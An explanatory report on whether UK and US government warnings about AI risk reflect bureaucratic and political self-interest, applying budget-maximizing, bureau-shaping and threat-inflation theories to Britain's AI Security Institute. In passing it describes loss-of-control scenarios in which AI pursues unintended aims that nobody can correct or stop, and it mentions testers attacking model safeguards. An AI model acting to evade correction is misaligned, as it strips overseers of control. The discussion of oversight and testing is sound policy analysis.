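# Bureaucratic and political gains from government warnings about AI risk

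## What governments have said about AI risk, and three claims about their motives

Since 2023, governments have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause grave harm. Based on those warnings, they have founded testing institutes, held international summits and given agencies new tasks. The people who issue the warnings often benefit from them, in ways such as getting a larger budget or hosting a summit. Two bodies of theory address whether such benefits shape what governments say. One deals with public bodies that seek larger budgets, and the other with politicians who take up a neglected issue in the hope of benefiting from it. Both apply to AI risk framing, which means presenting advanced AI mainly as a serious danger that calls for government action.

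### Frontier models and the harms that governments name

Most of the warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and summarise a contract, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did a single job, such as reading postcodes. As the technology improves, the category changes, so a frontier model of 2023 no longer counts as one in 2026. Governments agreed their first joint text on the subject at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also defines the frontier relative to current technology. It includes any highly capable general-purpose model that could match or exceed "today's most advanced models", as well as narrower systems with harmful abilities.

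The signatories worried mainly that people might misuse such models on purpose or fail to control them. Misuse concerned them most in cybersecurity and biotechnology, where a capable model might help an attacker find software flaws or help a poorly trained person make a pathogen. Loss of control means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and nobody can correct or stop it. The signatories wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they also discussed everyday problems such as bias and privacy.

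Michael Frank's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts the risks discussed at Bletchley into four groups: misuse, loss of control, unexpected capabilities (because developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do), and harms from AI's spread through society, such as discrimination and lost jobs. The social harms caused most of the argument. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked in a speech at the US embassy whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan. Many campaigners thought that the attention to frontier models came at the expense of people whom AI was already hurting, and some thought the large AI companies had influenced that focus. The delegates were fairly relaxed about the models of the day, which they judged "relatively easily controlled",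 but worried about future ones.

By late 2026 the British government was warning of much more immediate dangers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was advancing towards systems that could build their successors with little or no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) he called this "a dangerous tipping point". He was drawing on advice from AISI, the British government's AI testing body. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable evidence they would suffice for much more capable systems. They believed that AI could outrun human oversight but wrote that they "remain highly uncertain", a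 caveat that Burnham read out to the committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

### What a testing institute does

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the country's science department. It says it researches what advanced AI can do and how it affects people, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. Staff often get access to a model before the public does. They give it tasks related to a particular harm, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and compare its results with those of human experts or older models. They also attack its safeguards, trying to get it to comply with requests its developer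 trained it to refuse. AISI reports its findings to the developer and to ministers, and publishes some of them. In one comparison of hacking ability, it found that leading models anyone can download performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The American counterpart is a centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The term usually means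 an intellect far beyond the best human minds, but in American official papers it now means whatever the law already defined as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The draft guidance on which the centre sought public comment, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is therefore about AI in the ordinary sense. Uplift is the extra that a person can achieve with a model's help, and a tester can measure it by giving the same task to one group with the model and another without.

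Much of this testing depends on the companies' consent. In 2026, Burnham was offering AISI's evaluations to developers rather than requiring them. Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, described this request as a sharp change of course. The White House then completed a voluntary framework for the tests but withheld the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

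### Chronology

- 24 April 2023: Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 1 November 2023: 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, by the count of the UK government (2023).
- 2 November 2023: Ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).
- November 2023: British ministers launched AISI, the first body of its kind, as they told the UK Parliament.
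- February 2025: Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name.
- June 2025: The US Commerce Department took "Safety" out of the name of its own institute.
- 2 June 2026: Trump asked companies for time to assess frontier models before release.
- August 2026: The White House completed its testing framework and did not publish it.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signed the "super intelligence" order, which his staff presented in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).
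- 30 November 2026: Burnham warned of a tipping point, and AISI published its letter to him.
- 4 December 2026: Trump praised the new name and added "We have to be a little bit careful", a remark that appears in Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

Some entries promote AI rather than warn about it. Sunak's ministers presented their taskforce mainly as a way to spread AI through the economy and public services. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity, and it treated safety largely as a condition of public trust. The British government thus put its first £100 million into AI before it began seriously framing AI as a risk. Trump's renaming order was also celebratory. Promises about AI can benefit a politician as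 much as warnings can, so an account of why governments warn about AI also has to explain why the same governments promote it, sometimes in the same month.

### Gain, influence and inflation

The suspicion at Bletchley fell mostly on companies, which might want rules that keep out smaller rivals. A parallel suspicion falls on officials and politicians. Someone who says that governments talk up AI for their own benefit is usually making three claims at once:

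- GAIN: the author of a warning gets money, powers, votes or status from it.
- INFLUENCE: the prospect of that gain changed what the author said.
- INFLATION: what the author said exceeds the evidence available at the time.

An invented example shows how the first of these claims can be true while the other two are false. A flood agency's gauges show a river rising, and its forecasters estimate an 80 per cent chance that the water will top the town's bank by Thursday. The agency warns the town in those words. The river floods, people leave in time, and a grateful parliament doubles the agency's budget. GAIN is true. INFLATION is false because the gauges supported the 80 per cent estimate. It would still be false if the town had stayed dry, since that should happen one time in five when a forecast of 80 per cent is sound. INFLUENCE is also false if the agency always warns when its forecast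 passes 50 per cent, and did so in the years when nobody rewarded it.

Suppose parliament votes on the budget on Friday, and the head of the agency, hoping for money, calls a press conference about a forecast that would normally go out in a bulletin. The motive affected the publicity, but the figure is still 80 per cent, so INFLUENCE holds without INFLATION. If instead a forecaster who has never heard of the vote misreads a gauge and announces 99 per cent, INFLATION holds but INFLUENCE does not.

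The claims also need different evidence. Budgets, statutes and polls can establish GAIN. INFLUENCE needs a comparison, for example between a draft and the published text, or between what an agency says when money is at stake and what it says when it is not. INFLATION has to be judged on the technical evidence, whatever the speaker's motives.

For Burnham's warning, GAIN is by far the easiest of the three claims to document. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. His office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Budget came before the speech, so the speech cannot have won that money, although earlier warnings may have. The announcement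 is not evidence for or against INFLUENCE, because a prime minister would have made much the same speech whether he wanted a committee or feared the technology. On INFLATION, the directors' hedge counts somewhat in their favour. People trying to exaggerate have little reason to put "highly uncertain" in the very sentence a prime minister will quote, though a hedge does little to weaken a warning if listeners forget it.

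### Public choice theory

The case for suspecting INFLUENCE comes largely from public choice theory, which studies officials and politicians as people with their own interests. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, applied to government the same assumption of self-interest that economists applied to shoppers and firms. Many economists had until then treated government as a neutral body that corrects market failures. Buchanan later described the approach as "politics without romance". The interests need not be financial. An official may want promotion or a quieter working life, a politician may want re-election, and either may want a policy they sincerely think is right. The best-known application to public bodies is William Niskanen's model, in which heads of agencies seek the largest budget they can get. The theory's breadth is also a weakness, because if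 every motive counts as an interest, the theory fits any conduct. A public choice explanation is useful only if its author names the interest beforehand and can describe what an official without it would have done differently. Even a good explanation can support only GAIN and INFLUENCE, because facts about officials can't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Threat inflation, honest error and securitization

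Security scholars use the term threat inflation when someone describes a threat as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. Most of their work on it concerns war and terrorism. *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), edited by A. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, defines it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Chaim Kaufmann's 2004 article on how the Bush administration sold the invasion of Iraq lists four signs of it: claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible, worst-case assumptions on several largely unrelated questions, a stricter standard for reassuring intelligence than for alarming intelligence, and circular arguments. John Mueller used a simpler test in *Overblown* (2006). He compared American fear of international terrorism with its death toll since the late 1960s,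 which he found was about the same as that from lightning.

Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation as an "attempt", so nobody could establish it without first establishing a motive. Kaufmann identifies it mostly by features of the claims and by how the speaker handles evidence. His approach suits AI better, because we can judge INFLATION by the gap between words and evidence and leave purpose to INFLUENCE. That gap is still hard to judge, because Kaufmann's method requires disinterested experts who roughly agree, and Mueller's requires a long record of deaths. Neither was available at the time of Bletchley. CSIS's Frank found some people who thought superintelligence could arrive in the 2020s and others who thought language models were fundamentally flawed.

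A speaker who reports the evidence fairly may still turn out to be wrong, like the flood agency whose town stays dry. This is an honest error. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described a possible case in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He wrote that a decade or two earlier, governments had stressed the danger of a "Cyber 9/11" in "good faith but quite wrongly", and had neglected the ordinary software flaws through which criminals and spies were stealing data every day. If the evidence at the time pointed to catastrophe, the governments made an honest error. If it did not, they sincerely inflated the threat. If Martin is right that they acted in good faith, INFLUENCE is false of them, but either of these explanations could be true.

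Securitization, a term from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), means moving an issue out of normal politics and treating it as an emergency. A leader presents something as a threat to survival, claims the right to break the usual rules because of it, and succeeds if the audience accepts the claim. The definition does not require the threat to be real, so a mayor who suspends planning law to raise a flood bank has securitized the river even if the forecast was wrong. Exaggerating a danger without seeking emergency powers is not securitization. By this definition, the British warnings only partly qualify. The Bletchley signatories used the word "catastrophic" but called for "pro-innovation and proportionate" rules in the same text. Burnham used the language of urgency, but he told the committee that it was not "all doom" and proposed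 a Cabinet committee, a bill in Parliament and talks at the G20, all of which are part of normal politics.

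## How a bureau could profit from a threat: the budget-maximizing model and its rivals

Arguing over the annual budget is a normal part of politics, and a public body that warns of a danger often wants some of that money to deal with it. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the economist William Niskanen explained how such a body might get too much, an idea he developed in the book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). His bureaus are public bodies funded by a government grant instead of by selling what they produce. A bureau's sponsor is whoever sets the grant, whether a minister, a finance ministry or a committee of legislators.

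### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Niskanen argued that the things the head of a bureau might want, including salary, perks, power, public reputation and an easier job, all grow with the bureau's total budget. He thought that officials who mainly wanted to improve the world would also seek larger budgets, since improvements cost money. The budget-maximizing model therefore assumes only that heads of bureaus seek the largest budget their sponsor will grant, provided the money covers the cost of what they have promised to deliver.

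Heads of bureaus can get such budgets because they know what their work costs, while the sponsor knows only what each amount of output would be worth. The two sides also exchange a whole year's output for a whole year's budget, with no price for each unit. The head can therefore offer the sponsor a choice between nothing and a large package priced just below what the sponsor thinks it is worth, and the sponsor will accept the package. A smaller package might have been a much better deal, but nobody outside the bureau knows what it ought to cost.

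Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, restated the 1971 version of the model in a compact form. Let Q be the bureau's output, which for an AI testing institute might be the number of model evaluations it completes in a year. The value to the sponsor and the lowest possible cost are:

B(Q) = aQ − bQ²

C(Q) = cQ + dQ²

Here a is roughly what the first evaluation is worth, and b sets how quickly further ones lose value, since the first few catch the worst problems. The cost of the first evaluation is roughly c, and d sets how quickly costs rise as the institute runs short of skilled testers.

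The efficient output is the one that leaves the largest gap between value and cost. At that point one more evaluation is worth exactly what it costs, so a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, which gives:

Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)

The head of the bureau doesn't stop there. Up to a point, every extra evaluation raises the total value and with it the budget, and the gains on the early evaluations can pay for losses on the later ones. The head keeps adding output until the budget only just covers the cost. Setting aQ − bQ² equal to cQ + dQ² and dividing by Q gives:

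Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

This is exactly twice the efficient output. The exception is a bureau with very low costs, which stops at Q = a/2b because the sponsor's total valuation, and therefore the budget, is largest there. Its costs at that output are less than its budget, and Niskanen called the surplus "fat".

Suppose a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, with money in thousands of pounds. The efficient output is 80/4 = 20 evaluations, which are worth 1,600 and cost 800, so the public gains 800. The bureau's output is 80/2 = 40 evaluations. Their value, their cost and the bureau's budget are all 2,400, so the public gains nothing. An auditor would find no waste in the everyday sense, because every pound went on testing, but the last evaluation cost about 100 and was worth about 20. With much lower costs, such as c = 10 and d = 0.2, the bureau would stop at a/2b = 50 evaluations, collect 2,500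 and spend only 1,000 of it on necessary costs.

Niskanen ran a similar comparison with his own numbers. A competitive industry produced 100 units for 10,000, and a bureau facing the same costs and demand produced about 167 for 19,444. The suppliers' surplus, meaning what they earned above the minimum they would have accepted, was 1,250 under the industry and 3,472 under the bureau. He therefore expected suppliers to be among a bureau's strongest supporters. An AI institute's suppliers would include specialist researchers and firms that rent out computing power.

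### When the bureau also estimates the danger

Niskanen's model assumes that the sponsor can judge the value of a bureau's output without help. That is reasonable for a highways department, whose minister can see the traffic. But a minister deciding what another evaluation of a frontier AI model is worth needs to know how dangerous such models are, and much of that knowledge comes from the people who do the evaluations. Like other officials, those in a threat-assessing bureau can hide their costs, but they also supply part of the evidence the sponsor uses to judge the value of their work.

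If the institute's officials persuade the sponsor that a is 120 when it is really 100, the bureau's output rises to (120 − 20)/2 = 50, and its budget to 120 × 50 − 50² = 3,500. Overstating a by 20 per cent therefore raises the budget by 1,100, or 46 per cent. The true value of 50 evaluations is 100 × 50 − 50² = 2,500, so the sponsor overpays by 1,000, whereas it would have broken even without the exaggeration.

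If the danger has grown and a really is 120, the 50 evaluations are worth 3,500, and the bureau still receives its extra 1,100. In the terms used for Burnham's warning, GAIN is the same size whether or not INFLATION is true, so no one can tell from budget figures alone whether the warning the sponsor heard was inflated.

Niskanen anticipated some of this. He wrote that a bureau would often find it "rewarding to try to shift its demand function", and he expected officials to spend much of their time on promotion. He also noted that officials can gain by making sponsors less sensitive to cost, for instance by presenting a service as a military requirement to be met at any price. He did not explain in 1968 why a sponsor would believe the officials.

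That gap matters, because a sponsor who knows that officials profit from every increase in *a* has good reason to discount what they say. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 article by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models this kind of problem. In the model, an informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can convey only rough information, and none at all if their interests differ enough. A finance ministry that expects padding might treat a reported 120 as 100. Officials who honestly report 120 then lose money they should have had. So the jump from 2,400 to 3,500 requires a sponsor who trusts the officials or has heard something similar from a source with less to gain.

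### Officials who want slack

Niskanen soon became unhappy with part of his theory. Weimer, a former student who wrote his obituary, recalled evening seminars in which Niskanen worried that in the most common case, the bureaus in his model produced too much, but at the lowest possible cost. Few people who had dealt with a government office would have believed that it kept costs that low. Two economists in Quebec, Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, had proposed an alternative in 1974. They assumed that officials value both output and the discretionary budget, often called slack, which is the part of the budget above the lowest cost of producing the output.

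Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* uses two imaginary bureaucrats to show that the money a bureaucrat can spend freely can matter more than the total budget. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie. Friedman asked his readers whether anyone had already proposed this change to the theory, and Migué and Bélanger had done so decades earlier.

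In *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975), Niskanen accepted their criticism and rebuilt the model around an official's income and perks. A company's owners can take its profit home, but a civil servant can't pocket what is left of a grant. Officials therefore enjoy slack in other forms, such as extra staff or a gentler pace. If β is the weight an official's rewards place on output and γ the weight they place on slack, the preferred output becomes:

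Q = [(β + γ) / (β + 2γ)] × (a − c) / (b + d)

When γ is zero, the bureau produces 40 evaluations in the example, as in the original model. When β is zero, output falls to the efficient level of 20, but the sponsor still pays the full value of 1,600 for work that costs only 800. Equal weights give about 27 evaluations. Officials also gain from exaggeration in this version. If the sponsor believes that a is 120, officials who care only about slack deliver 25 evaluations for 2,375, and their slack rises from 800 to 1,250.

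### Sponsors who monitor and bargain

Miller and Moe thought the weak point of Niskanen's model was how it treated the sponsor, the legislature. In the model, the legislature in effect tells the bureau the most it would pay for each level of output, then lets the bureau choose. They found this odd, since legislators have the last word on real budgets. Niskanen argued that small committees oversee bureaus, that these committees attract the legislators who most want the service, and that the full legislature then votes yes or no on the committee's figure. Miller and Moe replied that research on budgeting had found that appropriations committees were rather frugal. They added that if keen committees were the cause of oversized budgets, the legislature would be to blame for organising itself that way.

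Miller and Moe then rebuilt the model with a representative committee that pays a flat price per unit and makes the final decision. The result depends largely on which side discloses its terms first. If the committee first reveals how much it would buy at each price, the head of the bureau quotes the price that produces the largest budget. In the example, that price is 50, and the committee buys 25 evaluations for 1,250. If the committee keeps its demand secret and makes the bureau first say how much it could supply at each price, the head can do no better than offer as much as each price will cover. The committee thus learns the bureau's true average cost and buys the efficient 20 evaluations for 800. So a bureau whose head wants the largest possible budget can still end up the right size. Miller and Moe admitted that these conditions were unrealistic, but thought them no more so than those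 behind the economist's model of perfect competition.

Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, concluded that a bureau oversupplies only if it can charge the sponsor the full value of every unit, and that a bureau with less bargaining power may even produce less than a private industry would. Niskanen discussed a model by Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe in which the sponsor pays for checks on the bureau, using duplicate bureaus, outside sources and informants lower down in the bureau, until a further check would cost more than it saves.

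These objections weaken the case for expecting threat inflation but do not eliminate it. Each arrangement in the table has the same mistake, a believed value of 120 when the true value is 100. The last two columns show the sponsor's actual gain after paying.

| Arrangement | Budget if sponsor believes 100 | Budget if sponsor believes 120 | Sponsor's true gain at 100 | Sponsor's true gain at 120 |
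|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-it-or-leave-it offer, officials want the largest budget | 2,400 | 3,500 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Take-it-or-leave-it offer, officials want only slack | 1,600 | 2,375 | 0 | −500 |
| Sponsor reveals its demand and pays per unit | 1,250 | 1,800 | 625 | 300 |
| Sponsor conceals its demand and pays per unit | 800 | 1,125 | 800 | 750 |

Hard bargaining cuts the reward for exaggerating from 1,100 to 325, and the harm to the sponsor from 1,000 to 50. But the best protection is also the hardest to use against a bureau that assesses threats, because a minister can hardly conceal an estimate of the danger from the officials who supplied it. A second estimate from people who do not share the bureau's budget would help more.

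### Two tests of budget maximization

Economists struggled to test the theory, because nobody can observe what a bureau's output is worth to its sponsor. According to Conybeare, Niskanen tested it by studying mergers. He found that some bureaus got larger budgets after merging than they would have had apart, and he took this as a sign that size brings bargaining power. Conybeare thought the elasticity of demand was a better test. Elasticity is the percentage by which a buyer increases purchases when the unit price falls by one per cent. A sponsor's total budget rises with output only until Q reaches a/2b, so officials who wanted the largest budget would never produce more than that. Up to that point, the elasticity is at least one (it is 1.5 in the worked example).

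Thomas McGuire collected the published estimates in 1981. According to Conybeare, three of the studies reported 19 elasticities, of which only 6 were above one. Taken literally, most of the others imply that bureaus could have raised their budgets by producing less, which is hard to reconcile with budget maximization. McGuire's explanation was that most of the studies covered local government, where sponsors know more about the services and are more involved in budget decisions. This is reasonable, and it makes the results weak evidence about a national institute working on a technology that few ministers understand.

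*The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), by the political scientist Julie Dolan, compared the spending preferences of the public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career officials in the American federal government. It used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 that covered 15 programmes. Government Executive (2002) reported that 47 per cent of the public wanted more spent on Social Security, the state pension system, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the executives. The executives were keener than the public on spending in only two areas, the environment and foreign aid.

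Dolan also looked for evidence that officials favoured their own agencies and found none. Executives at the health department wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled, and thought extra money would be better spent on schools. She acknowledged that members of the public tend to ask for more of everything while complaining that government wastes money, and that executives know more about existing budgets.

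Her results count against the idea that senior officials want more public spending in general, but they are weaker evidence about whether officials want more for their own bureau's running costs. Most Social Security money goes straight to pensioners, so the officials who administer it gain little from a larger sum. People may also think differently when answering a survey about national priorities than when filling in their own budget request. Weimer calls the overall empirical record mixed and says it is likely to stay so, because any test of a bureau's motives also has to assume something about how well the sponsor monitors it.

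### Officials who want interesting work, or a task of their own

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy built a rival theory, called bureau-shaping, on the difference between money that officials use and money that merely passes through their hands. He argued that senior officials want agreeable, high-status policy work in a small unit near the centre of power, and that large budgets often get in the way because they come with thousands of staff and routine services to run. Shaw's *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under* sets out the four budgets that Dunleavy distinguished. The core budget covers the bureau's own running costs. The bureau budget adds money paid to the private sector, including contracts and welfare benefits. The programme budget adds money that other public bodies spend on the bureau's behalf, and the super-programme budget adds what those bodies spend from their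 own funds under the bureau's control. Bureau-shaping officials care most about the core budget and are happy to lose the rest.

Shaw tested the theory on two New Zealand departments during a reform of welfare and employment services between 1997 and 1999. He compared the positions their officials took with what happened to their budgets and staff. The Department of Social Welfare fits the theory very well. Its managers had long wanted to stop delivering services, and they pressed for a merger that would move benefit payments out of the department. The department had 5,980 employees in June 1997. By late 1999, what remained was a policy ministry with fewer than 200 employees, and nearly all of its budget was core budget. Niskanen's original theory cannot explain why officials would campaign to lose almost their whole organisation.

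The Department of Labour fought the same reform because its leaders feared that their policy advisers would lose good information if the employment service left. It lost 1,294 of its 2,196 staff anyway, and its core budget shrank from a third of the programme budget to less than a quarter, when bureau-shaping predicts that this share should grow. The reform also began with politicians, whose coalition agreement had promised to combine the services. The theory fits one of the two departments, which is modest support, but that case does show that heads of bureaus sometimes prefer a smaller budget.

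The American political scientist James Q. Wilson offered another reason in *Bureaucracy* (1989), arguing that agency heads want autonomy, meaning undisputed control of a task, with few rivals and few outside constraints. They welcome money that comes without conditions, but a new task can bring more trouble than its funding is worth. As FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover resisted taking on drug enforcement because he feared it would corrupt his agents. On Wilson's theory, an AI institute would care at least as much about who tests models as about how much money is available for testing. A warning about AI in cyberattacks might help an intelligence agency claim a task that a standards body already has, even if the total budget stays the same.

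### Reputation and the fear of complaints

Daniel Carpenter's theory of reputation helps explain why a sponsor would believe a bureau, a question Niskanen left open. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), his study of American departments between 1862 and 1928, found that the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won real independence once many different groups outside government came to value their skills. The Interior Department did not win such independence. *Reputation and Power* (2010) examines the Food and Drug Administration, where a reviewer named Frances Kelsey had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The episode gave the agency a reputation for protecting the public, and Congress strengthened its powers over new drugs in 1962. By the tests used here, GAIN was true of Kelsey's caution and INFLATION was false.

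Officials who care about their reputation have reasons both to warn and to hold back. If a disaster happens and they gave no warning, people will question the institute's purpose. If they forecast a disaster and outsiders can show that the evidence was weak, the experts whose respect they need will stop listening. They will therefore probably make careful, checkable claims about what a model can do now. They have more freedom when forecasting what systems in the distant future will do, because a forecast with no date is very hard to prove wrong.

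The economist Clare Leaver studied a narrower motive, the wish to avoid complaints. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), Leaver argues that officials who want to serve the public may still make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and hide mistakes. In the model, as the Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* explains it, a regulator uses an imperfect test to choose between a tough and a generous decision, while someone who may affect the regulator's career watches. The regulated company complains only if the decision is tough. Less able regulators tend towards generous decisions because they know that their tests are less reliable and that a complaint is therefore more likely to expose a mistake. This tendency is stronger when a regulator's career depends more on reputation.

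Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. She reasoned that commissioners on short terms worry more about their next job and so start fewer formal reviews of a company's rates. Under the rival theory, capture, companies win regulators over with favours, so longer terms should lead to closer relations and fewer reviews. Between 1982 and 1990, the share of companies facing a review fell from about 64 per cent to about 5 per cent in states that shortened terms, and from about 57 per cent to about 25 per cent in states that kept long terms. She estimated the difference between the two declines at about 26 percentage points, significant only at the 10 per cent level. The published version of *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* also found that longer terms went with lower household electricity bills.

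The Cicero Institute notes that newly appointed commissioners may start fewer reviews because they are still learning the job, which Leaver acknowledged. It also argues that capture works through a company's wider influence as well as through favours, so capture and fear of complaints could be partly the same thing. The evidence supports the view that exposed regulators act more cautiously, but the reason is less clear.

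How fear of complaints affects officials' warnings about AI depends on who they expect to complain. Developers can object loudly to a harsh report on their own model, and where testing is voluntary they can also withdraw access. Officials who fear this would soften their reports on individual companies but still warn about AI in general, since a general warning gives no single firm much reason to object. But if officials expect the loudest complaints to come after an attack they failed to predict, the same fear would lead them to warn too much.

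### What each theory predicts for an AI institute

A growing budget is poor evidence for any of these theories, because an institute staffed entirely by selfless people would also ask for more testers if models were becoming more capable. Decisions on which the theories disagree are better evidence. A budget maximizer offered a large licensing scheme to run would accept it, a bureau-shaper would try to pass it to someone else, and an official who wanted autonomy would first ask which other agencies had a say. Reassuring results are also useful evidence, because budget maximization does not predict that an institute would announce, just before a budget decision, that it had found a model less dangerous than people feared.

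The first row of the table describes officials who act without self-interest, as a baseline for the others.

| Theory | Budget | Staff | Tasks | Public statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-interest | Rises and falls with the evidence of danger | Enough for the work | Those the institute does better than others | Match the evidence, including reassuring results |
| Budget maximization | The most that ministers will grant | Grows with the budget | Almost any that bring money | Stress danger and need, especially before budget decisions |
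| Discretionary budget | High for the amount of work delivered | More people than the work needs, or lighter duties | Those whose cost outsiders can't check | Stress danger and say little about costs |
| A sponsor who monitors and bargains | Close to cost, if ministers have other sources of advice | Close to what the work needs | Those that ministers choose to buy | Still lean towards danger, but exaggeration earns less |
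| Bureau-shaping | Modest, and mostly spent on the institute itself | A small group of experts close to ministers | Research and policy advice, with routine testing passed to others | Favour large policy questions over routine results |
| Autonomy | Grows if the money brings few conditions | Specialists in one core task | Those with no rival, avoiding shared or contentious work | Stress what only this institute can do |
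| Reputation | Grows as outside experts and ministers come to trust the institute | Well-known specialists | Those that display skill | Careful about claims that others can check, bolder about distant risks |
| Avoiding criticism | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Few that require a ruling against a powerful company | Mild about named companies, and alarmed in general if officials fear blame for a missed danger |

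## The British institute: budget, staff and warnings

AISI is a good case for testing the budget-maximizing model because British ministers have repeatedly raised its funding while relying on its staff to tell them how dangerous AI is.

### Funding and staff since 2023

The institute grew out of the taskforce that Sunak's government gave £100 million in 2023. Its next large settlement came in the June 2025 Spending Review, which fixed departments' budgets for several years. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged £240 million for AISI, according to the legal news service Out-Law. On 24 October 2026 her successor, John Healey, announced an extra £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

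These sums cover different periods and are hard to convert into yearly budgets. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30. If AISI's £240 million covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, and spreading Healey's £120 million over those years would raise that to £90 million. Ministers' totals are also hard to reconcile. The Prime Minister's Office said the last Spending Review provided £200 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services combined, which is less than Reeves pledged to AISI alone.

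Staff figures are even less complete. Ministers put the technical staff at over 30 in May 2024, when they announced an office in San Francisco, and by 2025 the institute gave a figure of more than 100. Every theory in the previous section is consistent with such growth in a new body whose subject is changing quickly. Some of the money probably goes to higher pay rather than extra output, because AI companies compete for the same people.

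Ministers have put much more money into building AI than into testing it. Out-Law's list for the 2025 Spending Review includes up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, about three times AISI's settlement, and at least £1 billion for ARIA, an agency that funds scientific and technological breakthroughs. Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader* reports that Reeves and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, later announced £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technologies. According to IFA Magazine, the government also set aside £400 million for new supercomputer chips and £120 million, as much as AISI's entire increase, for an AI hardware scheme. Start-ups could compete for another £100 million, according to *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

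An official who only wanted to run a big AI budget would therefore have done better to promise growth than to warn of danger. This doesn't rule out self-interest among AISI's directors, who run a testing institute and can't easily turn it into a supercomputer project. Danger may well be their best argument for funding, even if other officials can get more money by promising growth.

### What the October 2026 package paid for

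Healey announced AISI's £120 million four days before his Budget, in a long list of AI measures. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the sum of the itemised amounts at £621 million. The table gives each item's share of that total.

| Item | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for testing, research and technical standards | 120 | 19% |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, to detect biological threats using AI | 100 | 16% |
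| Other biological surveillance, and medical countermeasures | 65 | 10% |
| A centre to find cyber weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy | 70 | 11% |
| National Cyber Shield, to defend networks with AI agents | 60 | 10% |
| Sovereign AI Fund, to invest in British AI companies | 60 | 10% |
| Everything else | 146 | 24% |

The final Budget went a little further, with more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026).

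The first five rows make up the £415 million for security, of which the AI Security Institute (AISI) received 29 per cent. The other £295 million went on biological and cyber threats. AISI studies both, listing cyber misuse and dual-use science (research that could help either a doctor or an attacker) among its risk domains. A budget maximizer would have tried to bring the new programmes in-house, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described the biosecurity lab as "a major new global institution", which suggests it will be separate from AISI.

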